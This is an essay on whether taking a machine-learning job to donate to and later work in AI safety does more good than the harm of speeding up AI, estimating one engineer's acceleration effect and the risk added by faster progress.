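# Earning and training in machine learning before AI safety work: can the harm of speeding up AI outweigh the donations?

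## The argument and the choice it concerns

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all current AI uses it, and jobs in the field tend to pay well. Some people considering these jobs also believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They think the job could help them prevent one, because they could donate part of their salary to AI safety organisations and learn skills to use later in safety work themselves. Critics, many of whom share this fear, object that the job helps make AI more powerful sooner, and that this may do more harm than the donations and skills can offset.

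The choice usually comes early in a career. A 22-year-old computer science graduate who worries about AI might have three options. She could take a machine learning job, perhaps at a company that trains large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or at a bank that uses machine learning to spot fraud. She could take a well-paid job outside AI, such as building databases for a payments company. Or she could live on less and try to enter AI safety directly, through a fellowship, a junior research post or some months of unpaid study.

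Accounts differ on how open that last route is. According to *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, a primer from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, organisations working on the risks of AI offer hundreds of jobs. A beginner may be able to get an entry-level job or a fellowship straight away, and otherwise should expect to spend one to three years building a useful skill first. A computer science student who recently described the same dilemma online planned instead to work in software or machine learning and donate, because there seemed to be so few safety jobs and so many applicants. The two accounts can both be right, because most of the jobs 80,000 Hours has in mind are in management, policy, communications and similar fields, which leaves fewer for a graduate whose main skill is programming.

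The options also overlap. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they employ safety researchers too. Someone who joins one of them to do safety research has taken the first and third options at once. 80,000 Hours reports that some people who worry about AI would avoid these companies altogether, while others want a few worried people working at even the most reckless of them, or think it good to strengthen the most responsible one.

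### The terms of the dispute

Existential risk is the probability of human extinction, or of some equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that left no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, and so would AI systems permanently taking control, even if people survived. A cyberattack that shut every hospital in a country for a week would be terrible but not existential, because the country could recover. The graduate wants to reduce existential risk specifically, rather than the harms of AI in general. She could take a job that makes AI less biased or less prone to factual errors without reducing existential risk.

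Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI systems more capable rather than safer. An engineer who finds a way to train the same language model with half the computing power is doing capabilities work, because the company can now train a stronger model for the same money. A colleague who tests whether the model deceives its users is doing safety work. Job titles are a poor guide to whether someone does capabilities work. A "machine learning engineer" might speed up training runs or maintain a bank's fraud filter, and maintaining the filter probably does very little to bring powerful AI closer.

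Earning to give means taking a job for its pay in order to donate a large part of it. For example, an engineer might earn $200,000 a year, pay tax, live on $80,000 and donate $50,000 to a safety research group. The job itself need not do any good, because the good comes from what the group does with the money. The idea spread among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and they still argue over who should follow it. In *a rapid response to celeste re e2g*, Nottingham answers a fellow blogger who had called earning to give the right default for effective altruists who are neither geniuses nor saints.

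Career capital is whatever makes a person more useful in later jobs. 80,000 Hours divides it into skills, connections and credentials; savings and character also count. In two years of training large models, the graduate would learn how such systems fail, meet people who might later hire her, and gain an employer's name on her CV that a research group would recognise. None of this reduces existential risk while she is acquiring it, and it will do so later only if she moves to work where she can use it.

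The last basic term is marginal effect, the difference that one more worker or dollar makes, given what everyone else already contributes. It is easy to confuse with the average effect. If 500 engineers bring out a new model in a year, a 501st may contribute less than the average engineer, because the best tasks have gone to others, or more, if she clears a bottleneck. Nottingham's objection to earning to give largely concerns the marginal effect of donations. Anthropic employees who sympathise with effective altruism may soon have several billion dollars to give away, and a salaried donor's gift would then add to theirs. It could still be worth making, but its value would depend on what the larger donors had left unfunded.

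### An exchange from 2022

In April 2022 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology raised a version of the graduate's choice in an online discussion among people who worry about AI, prompted by an essay that put humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI close to zero. The student was in the last year of a computer science degree and had been wavering between AI and a career in distributed systems (programs that run across many computers at once) or cryptography, with the aim of earning to give. After reading the essay, the student and one of two friends in the same position decided against working on AI or on its safety.

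An alignment researcher, someone who studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, replied that one pessimist's view was a poor reason to dismiss a whole field. The researcher added in passing that choosing distributed systems or cryptography over AI looked unwise if the student's goal was to earn to give.

Another participant accepted the point about money but rejected the advice. They argued that the other two fields are much less likely to increase existential risk, and that people who want to help the world should not work on the most dangerous technology humanity is developing without some plan for making it go better. They thought it might even be worth paying people to stay out of AI, especially those interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Going into AI therefore seemed to them harmful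 on balance, even for someone who made good money there. They allowed that some AI jobs probably make no real difference to AGI, but said that many of the best-paid ones do, either because they involve research or because they help commercialize AI, which draws in more funding and talent.

The researcher had claimed that work in AI pays better, and the critic that it does more harm. Both claims can be true, and the critic began by agreeing with the first. To settle the matter, they needed a common measure for pay and harm, and neither offered one. The idea of paying people to stay out of the field provides the beginnings of one. Suppose that a donor who funds AI safety would, on reflection, pay $100,000 a year (an invented figure) to keep one engineer out. That donor must think the engineer's work does at least as much harm as $100,000 of safety funding does good. By the donor's reckoning,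 the engineer would have to give away more than $100,000 a year before the donations outweighed the harm.

The part about pay rested on a misunderstanding. The student meant cryptocurrency and was thinking of founding a startup, while the researcher had taken "cryptography" in its older sense, the science of codes. Once that was clear, the researcher still guessed that AI was usually the better way to make money, but held the view loosely and thought it depended on the person. The student had read that deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) had produced surprisingly little economic value, and was unsure that it paid at all. ChatGPT came out seven months later, and that doubt is now harder to defend. The critic's worry about harm is still as strong, because people will face the trade-off between donations and harm more often as AI jobs pay better.

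### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the case against the machine learning job has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The job speeds up AI: it brings forward the arrival of dangerously powerful AI by some amount of time.
2. Faster AI progress raises existential risk.
3. The risk that the job adds in this way is greater than the risk that the worker's donations and skills remove.
4. So the job is worse than an alternative open to the same person.

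The worker's acceleration is the amount of time in the first premise. Its size depends on how much one person contributes to a field that already employs many others, and on whether someone else would do the same work if she turned the job down. An acceleration of a few minutes would still satisfy the premise as worded, but the size matters for what follows.

The second premise needs a reason to think that AI would be safer if it arrived later, for instance that researchers and governments would use the extra time well. This view is common among people who advise on these careers. 80,000 Hours, for example, thinks that slowing the growth of capabilities at the right moment would most likely be good, though hard to achieve without other bad effects. In the same primer, it recommends machine learning engineering and earning to give as early-career options. These positions are consistent only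 if some ways of doing both speed up AI very little, or if the benefits outweigh the harm of speeding it up.

The first two premises together give the size of the harm. If the job brings dangerous AI forward by a time *t*, and each unit of time it is brought forward adds *r* to existential risk, the harm is roughly *t* × *r*. If either factor is zero, so is the harm. If *r* is negative, because slower progress would for some reason be more dangerous, the acceleration counts in favour of the job. To establish the harm, a critic must therefore show both that machine learning engineers speed up AI and that speeding it up is dangerous.

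Assessing the third premise requires knowing how much a donated dollar helps AI safety and how much the skills are worth, including how many of the people who plan to move into safety work do so. The harm and the benefit then have to be measured in the same unit. Both are tiny, since one engineer can hardly change the fate of humanity much in either direction, so showing that the harm is small doesn't help unless the benefit is larger.

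The conclusion does not require the third premise. Some people hold that taking part in dangerous work is wrong even when the good effects outweigh the bad, much as most people would not accept a factory owner's donations to a hospital as an excuse for poisoning the river. For them, the open question is whether donations can justify harmful work at all, which no estimate of the sums involved can answer.

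### Money, skill and the alternative

People who defend the machine learning job often cite both the money and the skills, but the two benefits work differently. Money helps as soon as a good organisation spends it, and a dollar from a payments company buys the same research as a dollar from an AI company. The financial case for the AI job therefore rests only on its pay premium, the amount by which it pays more than the best job she could take outside AI development. Skills help later, if at all, and depend on the work she does rather than on her pay. Working on the bank's fraud filter might fund a great deal of safety research but teach her little that a safety team needs.

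The two benefits also trade off against each other. If she leaves for a modestly paid safety job after two years, her large donations end. If she stays for thirty, she may donate a fortune, but she never uses her skills on safety. An estimate that credits her with both thirty years of giving and a career in safety research counts the same years twice. She also keeps speeding up AI for as long as she does capabilities work.

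She could also get each benefit another way. A well-paid job outside AI would give her money to donate, and a fellowship or junior research post would teach her skills through work on AI safety itself. A machine learning job might be better training than the first and fund more donations than the second, and still be a worse choice than either once its harm is counted.

The fourth step mentions an alternative because the three premises show only that the job is worse than doing nothing, and nobody is choosing between a job and nothing. The job can be better or worse than the alternative, depending on what the alternative is, as some invented figures show. The unit is some very small amount of existential risk.

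| Option | Removed by donations | Removed by later safety work | Added by speeding up AI | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning job | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Well-paid job outside AI | 7 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Modestly paid job outside AI | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Unpaid route into safety | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

On these figures the third premise is false, because the machine learning job removes 11 units of risk and adds only 6. The conclusion is still true for a graduate who has an offer from the payments company. But if the graduate's only other offer is the modestly paid job, the machine learning job is the better choice, even though nothing about that job or about AI has changed.

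The alternative has to be something the person would really do, and it needs the same scrutiny as the AI job. The student of 2022 had Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, in mind as a model for earning to give through cryptocurrency. That November FTX went bankrupt, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers. The zeros in the table's fourth column cover only the risk from faster AI, so a fair comparison also has to include the other kinds of harm a job outside AI can do.

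## How much one machine learning job speeds up AI

The first premise in the case against the machine learning job is that it makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. One simple way to estimate how much sooner is to divide the field's progress by the number of people who produce it. If 5,000 researchers and engineers advance the most capable models, each contributes on average 1/5,000 of a year's progress, or about 1 hour and 45 minutes, per year of work.

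The graduate's decision, though, only changes whether the field has 5,000 people or 5,001. Her marginal effect is probably smaller than the average share, partly because her colleagues must spend time explaining the project to her and checking her code. One AI researcher quoted in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) said that a project can slow down as engineers join it, because they all have to review one another's changes. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar delay at companies where AI tools had raised the amount of code by 30%. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the time to review and merge a change rose by 49%, and the companies did not finish significantly more software.

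### One more among N

In a simple model, the rate of AI progress is proportional to *N*^λ, where *N* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by about 41%, and if λ is 0, extra researchers make no difference.

Adding one researcher multiplies the rate of progress by ((*N* + 1)/*N*)^λ, which is about 1 + λ/*N* when the field is large. A year of her work therefore puts the field about λ/*N* of a year ahead of where it would otherwise be. The average researcher's share of a year's progress is 1/*N*, so λ is the ratio of the marginal effect to the average one.

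With λ at 0.4 and *N* at 5,000, the fraction is 0.00008. A year has 525,600 minutes, so one year of her work brings dangerous AI forward by about 42 minutes, and five years by three and a half hours. Both inputs are illustrative. Nobody has an agreed count of the people who matter, or a reliable measurement of λ, and the answer moves a good deal with each:

| Acceleration per year of work | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 5,000 | *N* = 50,000 |
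|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 53 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| λ = 0.4 | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| λ = 0.8 | 7 hours | 84 minutes | 8 minutes |

The largest figure is 400 times the smallest, but even the largest is less than a working day.

Her work adds as much progress as the field makes in 42 minutes at this year's pace. If progress later runs twice as fast for reasons unrelated to her work, such as chip factories that open on a fixed date, the field could make that much progress in 21 minutes, so she brings dangerous AI forward by only 21 minutes. But if the later speed-up comes from earlier progress, because better AI helps to build better AI, her work brings the speed-up forward too, and dangerous AI still arrives the full 42 minutes sooner.

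### Ordinary workers and exceptional ones

The model treats all workers as equal, and people who know the field disagree about whether that is reasonable. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. It published the 11 replies it received anonymously in *Anonymous advice*.

One of these experts made an estimate similar to the one above. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the field by 1/6,000. If progress grew in proportion to headcount, each year of that person's work would speed up AI by 88 minutes, or by 35 minutes with λ at 0.4. The expert thought that having someone in the field who worried about safety would likely help safety much more than the speedup would harm it, but did not extend this argument to large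 companies or funders, whose decisions affect progress far more than one worker does.

Conference attendance is a rough measure of *N*. Many of those authors were academics, and another respondent doubted that most academic machine learning addresses the obstacles to AGI. But plenty of engineers who train the largest models never publish at NeurIPS. The count also predates ChatGPT and the hiring that followed. The relevant number today could be well above or below 6,000.

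Another respondent objected to using headcount. The expert said that AI is a small field where talent is extremely concentrated, and that individual top researchers and engineers are responsible for large amounts of the total progress. On this view, a talented person who chose safety work over capabilities work would slow capabilities progress as well as speed up safety progress.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 5,000 workers produce half of all progress and the other 4,950 produce the rest. With λ at 0.4, each of the 50 speeds up AI by about 35 hours per year of work, and each of the others by about 21 minutes. A graduate with a 1% chance of being one of the 50 has an expected effect of 42 minutes, the same as if all 5,000 contributed equally. So the concentration of talent changes her estimate only if she knows something about her own ability. An offer from a frontier AI company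 is some evidence of that ability. If it raised her chance from 1% to 5%, her expected effect would be about two hours.

Neither expert offered data on how unequal contributions are. A third thought that an engineer or researcher usually has a small marginal impact, which allows for the exceptional people the second expert had in mind. A graduate who hasn't published anything should probably start from the figure for an ordinary contributor and raise it if her work turns out to be unusually good.

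Estimating from headcount also leaves out what her work leads other people to do. Another respondent pointed out that capabilities work can encourage others to do more of it, or to spend more on training large models. An engineer who helps build a demonstration that brings in a billion dollars of investment may speed up AI more through that investment than through her own labour. Most engineers never do this, but for those who do, λ/*N* is an underestimate.

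### Whether someone else would take the job

The estimate so far assumes that the field has one person fewer if she stays out. But many people apply to AI companies, and if she turns the job down, the company may hire the runner-up. *N* then stays the same, and her effect is only the difference between her work and the runner-up's. If the runner-up would be 90% as productive, her effect shrinks from 42 minutes to about four.

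This understates how much the job speeds up AI if the runner-up goes on to work in AI anyway. Suppose that she accepts and the runner-up joins another AI company, perhaps displacing a third person. The chain ends either when someone leaves the field or never enters it, so that the field is no larger than before, or when a company fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, so that the field grows by one person.

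In standard labour economics, the usual outcome is somewhere in between. One more willing worker lowers pay very slightly, so companies hire a little more and some other people look for work in other fields. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to pay, she adds half a worker to the field, which speeds up AI by 21 minutes in the example. If companies would hire almost anyone good enough at the going rate, she adds nearly one whole worker.

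80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) rejects the replaceability argument for two practical reasons. (It also objects on moral grounds to doing harmful work because someone else would.) The first is that a job offer is evidence that the person chosen would do the work better than the next candidate, even though hiring rounds are imperfect. That is true, but it only shows that her effect is more than zero. When hundreds of capable people apply, the gap between the top two candidates may be slight.

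The other, stronger reason is that high salaries and fast hiring suggest these companies are short of talent, so a larger supply of it means more work gets done. But pay is an imperfect measure of how much someone speeds up AI. If a company spends a billion dollars training a model, an engineer who makes the process 0.1% cheaper saves it a million, so it can pay her very well for a small technical improvement. It would also pay well for work that takes customers from a rival but does nothing to advance the field.

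80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It is hard to model, but leaving it out means assuming that nobody else would take the job if she turned it down. That is the least likely case for a junior post with many qualified applicants. The assumption is much closer to the truth for a specialist with rare skills.

### Computers or people

AI researchers test their ideas by experiment, often by training a model with some change and seeing whether it improves. These experiments need a lot of computing power, or compute. One more researcher adds a lot if a company's computers sit idle because nobody has written the next experiment, but she mainly makes the queue longer if the computers are busy and other experiments are already waiting.

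In March 2024 Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their past projects would have gone, and how much faster AI as a whole would advance.

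Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments. Their estimates of the overall pace ranged from about 2 times normal (ten years of progress in four or five) to 20 times normal (60 years of progress in three). They also saw ways to get more out of the same computers, such as avoiding subtle errors, choosing experiments better and running them at a smaller scale. One thought that some kinds of work, such as adapting a finished model to a special purpose, were short of talent rather than compute.

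These answers imply a rough range for λ. If 900 times the labour makes progress twice as fast, then 900^λ = 2, and λ is about 0.10. If it makes progress 20 times as fast, λ is about 0.44. The 0.4 in the worked example is near the top of this range. With 5,000 people in the field, one more would speed up AI by 11 to 46 minutes per year of work.

The conversion is crude, partly because the first extra worker probably adds more than the exponent for a 900-fold increase implies. On the other hand, faster thinking does not cause the crowding that comes with more people, so the interviews slightly overstate the effect of extra staff. The interviews also covered only five researchers, whom Forethought found through its professional contacts and considers most representative of researchers who expect fast progress.

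*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a more formal estimate, based on spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In its model, algorithmic progress depends on research effort, which combines labour and compute. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, staff can largely make up for scarce compute, but if it is near 0, extra staff are of little use without extra compute.

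The two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The first used raw compute and gave a σ of 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted towards it, as one would expect if it can replace people. The second used the number of experiments a company could afford to run near the size of the largest current models, and gave a σ of −0.10, which is indistinguishable from 0. Those models had grown so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, yet experiments took up a growing share of spending.

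The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are 27 observations, and the headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff. The paper also had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year. It warns that if this ratio changed a lot, the second result could be badly wrong.

σ matters less for a single worker than for a 900-fold increase. According to economic theory, if a company divides its research budget efficiently between people and computers, a 1% increase in staff raises research effort by 1% times the share of the budget spent on staff. If a company spends a quarter of its research budget on researchers and the rest on experiments, 1% more researchers raises research effort by 0.25%. Crowding lowers this figure. If it falls to 0.175%, the λ of the simple model is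 0.175 and the graduate's effect is about 18 minutes a year. She would add even less at a company that cannot buy as many chips as it wants, because such a company is shorter of compute than its budget suggests.

Research on algorithms is also only part of AI progress. Companies get better models by spending more on training, and that spending doesn't depend much on any one engineer. If better algorithms account for half of progress, she speeds up AI by nine minutes rather than 18.

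### AI systems as colleagues

AI now does much of the work that *N* is meant to count. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much difference this makes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

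Staff who used Anthropic's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's findings, that using AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If 12 times the labour produces 1.7 times the rate of progress, λ would be about 0.2. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. If the true gain was fourfold, λ would be nearer 0.4.

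A tool that makes everyone more productive does not, by itself, change the graduate's effect on the date. If all 5,000 people become 12 times as productive, the field moves faster, but she is still one of 5,000 and adds λ/*N*. Her effect shrinks when AI systems work in place of people, which Whitfill and Wu represent by adding the number of AI copies to the number of human researchers. If AI systems can do the work of another 45,000 people, she is one of 50,000, and her effect falls from 42 minutes to about four.

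Her effect could also grow for a time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that must all be done, some of which only humans can do. When AI finishes its tasks quickly, the human tasks limit the pace of research, so one more person who can do them is worth more than before. As AI improves, the range of tasks that only humans can do narrows.

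In late 2026, people still do much of this work. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

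Writing code is a shrinking part of what people contribute. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but METR found that progress had only about doubled. If writing code no longer limits the company's progress, an engineer hired mainly to do it speeds up AI less than she would have a few years ago.

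People have also had an advantage in judgement, which matters most when compute is scarce. A researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same compute, and *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm* describes this "research taste" as a multiplier on compute. A few people with unusually good judgement could therefore contribute far more than other researchers.

AI systems may soon supply that judgement too. Lifland and colleagues forecast that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. If they are right, a graduate who starts in 2027 will probably have most of her effect in her first year or two, so multiplying 42 minutes by the length of her career would overstate her effect.

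### The size of the effect

On these figures, if the field has about 5,000 people, an ordinary engineer speeds up AI by between a few minutes and an hour per year of work. An exceptional one might speed it up by a day or more. A single insight could matter far more. One of the experts who replied to 80,000 Hours considered a stroke of genius that brings AGI six months closer. An ordinary engineer who speeds up AI by 42 minutes a year would need more than 6,000 years to do the same. The expert added that someone who had such an idea would have some choice about whether to tell her employer.

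## Whether faster AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe

The harm the graduate does by bringing dangerous AI forward by 42 minutes depends on *r*, the existential risk added per unit of time by which AI arrives earlier. If the risk would be 10% with arrival in 2031 and 12% with arrival in 2030, *r* is 2 percentage points per year.

Few people have estimated how much the speed of AI progress changes the risk. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in the discussion of *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously* that a well-run one-year pause would cut the risk from about 40% to 20%. If the graduate's 42 minutes changed the risk at the same rate, each year of her work would add 0.0016 percentage points, or about 1 in 60,000.

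That is probably too high for her, even setting aside Greenblatt's very low confidence in the figures. In the pause he described, a company spends a year's worth of its resources on safety at about the time AI can do AI research by itself. If the graduate stays out of the field, powerful AI arrives slightly later, but no company moves staff or computers to safety work. The overall level of risk also limits *r*. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's leaders put the risk from misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) at about a fifth of his own estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 8% cannot believe that a year's delay removes 20 percentage points. If the delay halved that risk, *r* would be 4.

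People dispute the sign of *r* as well as its size, because faster progress changes more than the time left to prepare. One expert who replied to 80,000 Hours said that faster progress does harm by leaving less time for safety research and governance, and for careful people to reach influential positions. The expert counted it as a benefit that fewer organisations would be building AGI at the decisive moment. World politics would also have less time to change, which could be good or bad. The expert thought the considerations on each side had similar weight and advised against confidence in any answer.

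### Time for research, laws and careers

One argument that faster AI progress is harmful is that safety research takes time. Joe Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that humanity will fail if, at any stage, developers lack the time to make sure the next AI systems won't destroy it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, where Carlsmith works, made a similar argument in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment.

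Hiring more safety researchers can make up for some lost time. If a team has to test a model for 100 dangerous abilities, twice as many testers can finish in about half the time. But extra people help much less when each step depends on the result of the last. Another expert consulted by 80,000 Hours imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that survives for only five years after AGI arrives. If progress is steady, researchers solve a twentieth of the problem in each year before AGI and a tenth in each year after it. They can solve half the problem in the last five years, so they must start ten years before AGI to finish. If AGI arrives a year sooner than that, they leave a twentieth of the problem unsolved, however many of them there are.

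AI systems may do much of this research, and faster than people can, which would make a year of human research before AGI less valuable. Carlsmith expects such automation to help a great deal, but notes that the amount of time the AI systems have still matters. The systems could also speed up capabilities research in the meantime, unless someone holds it back.

Laws and institutions also need time to adapt. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei contrasted the slowness of political institutions with the speed of AI progress. In four years, Amodei wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues more broadly that rapid change will strain already fragile social institutions and that people need a chance to adapt.

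Extra time only helps if governments use it, and they may not. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slower pace, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. But Carlsmith thinks political will might shift dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If so, an extra month after that shift would be worth much more than an extra month now.

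Slower AI progress could also give safety researchers time to reach senior posts. A researcher who joins a company in 2027 might need five years to reach a post where she can stop a dangerous release. If the release comes in 2030, she will be too junior to stop it. But colleagues who don't worry about the risk also gain seniority over time, so a delay helps only if careful people gain influence relative to them.

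### Pressure on rivals

One company's progress can make others hurry. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies argued in an open letter that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories were asking for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

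In an example from Carlsmith, two countries can each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. From one country's perspective, the risk of extinction is 50% if it gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is also rushing, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival is holding back. Each country therefore has reason to do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a deer only if they all cooperate.

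In such a situation, a burst of progress that convinces the rival that a race has begun could add 40 percentage points of risk, even if it brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. A junior engineer's ordinary work is very unlikely to convince the rival of that, but a dramatic product launch might. But Carlsmith acknowledges that someone who doesn't believe in the risk may rush regardless. If one of the leading developers is already rushing, there is no restraint left for further progress to undermine, and this part of *r* is close to zero.

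### Reasons why a delay might not help

Many arguments against slowing AI down concern the means of doing it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. For example, AI work might move underground or into the military, or a government might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the ban. Hardly any of these apply to the graduate, because she can choose to build databases for a payments company without a government ban on AI work.

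Compute overhang, one of the items on Bostrom's list, does apply to her. It is a stock of unused computing power that could make progress sudden once development catches up. Suppose the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, but researchers take two years longer than expected to learn how to use it. They could then train a model with 16 times as much computing power all at once, instead of in two fourfold steps. There would be no intermediate model for safety researchers to study and institutions to adjust to. An expert who replied to 80,000 Hours made the same point about money, arguing that if companies spend more on training now, they have less room to increase their spending abruptly when AGI is near.

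An overhang builds up only if computing power keeps growing while AI progress slows. Slower progress may also slow the growth of computing power, because chipmakers expand largely to serve AI companies, which buy fewer chips if their models disappoint customers. If an overhang does build up, some of the delay still remains unless AI progress later catches up completely. Overhang therefore makes *r* smaller, but it makes *r* negative only if the sudden catch-up does more harm than the remaining delay does good.

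One possible advantage of advanced AI arriving early is that fewer developers would be involved. Each additional developer might be careless, and any agreement would have to include it. Alberto thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier, and a few more years might let others catch up. But even two companies can race each other. Carlsmith is also comparatively optimistic that domestic regulation could restrain several companies in one country. If it could, a few more American developers would matter less than a few more countries.

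#### A lead for a careful company

Which developers are ahead may matter more than how fast AI advances overall. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company could reduce risk by moving faster, even if powerful AI then arrived sooner. A company three months ahead of its rivals can stop for three months to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". According to Amodei, Anthropic did something like this in 2026 when it held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead.

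In November 2026 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical response, objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check when training starts. A company's lead reduces risk only if the company uses it to improve safety, and prospective employees largely have to trust that it will.

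Amodei also defends a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition for staff and customers to make other companies adopt them. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and encourages others to do both. Since Amodei admits that a company could set a good example from second place, it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on speed.

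The same argument applies to competition between countries. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If their AI would be more dangerous, progress in the United States could reduce risk while progress in China increased it. *r* would then differ between employers. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough that this worry is manageable.

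#### Better models to study

Some safety research needs capable models. For instance, researchers cannot learn much about how well one AI system helps people check another's work until both systems are good at the task. Bostrom's model is built on the same idea. In it, safety research advances at a moderate pace before AGI exists. Once researchers can study the real system, they make very rapid progress for some weeks or months, and fast progress for perhaps another year, before the easy discoveries run out. If the launch date is fixed, reaching AGI a month earlier would therefore make the launch safer. In many of his scenarios, Bostrom favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it.

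But the launch date isn't fixed. If competition forces the company to release its AGI immediately, an engineer who brings AGI forward by a month also brings forward its release, and no one gets the extra month of study. The shortage of good models to study is also less serious than it was, and safety researchers have plenty to do before anyone trains a stronger one. In September 2026 Amodei called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

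### Safety work that speeds up AI

Capabilities work and safety work are hardest to separate in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Many researchers consider RLHF an alignment technique because it makes a model more likely to do what people want, but it also makes the model a better product.

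Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), published about two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that the work had helped researchers move on to harder alignment problems and that other people would have developed the method before long. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

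A critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had brought around $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities. Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, showed a real but modest difference. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved too badly to be a viable product. That evidence was weak because it depended on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

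Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared figures. The critic estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that, and guessed that such an increase, if it lasted, would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. On that view, it would bring AGI forward by three to ten weeks.

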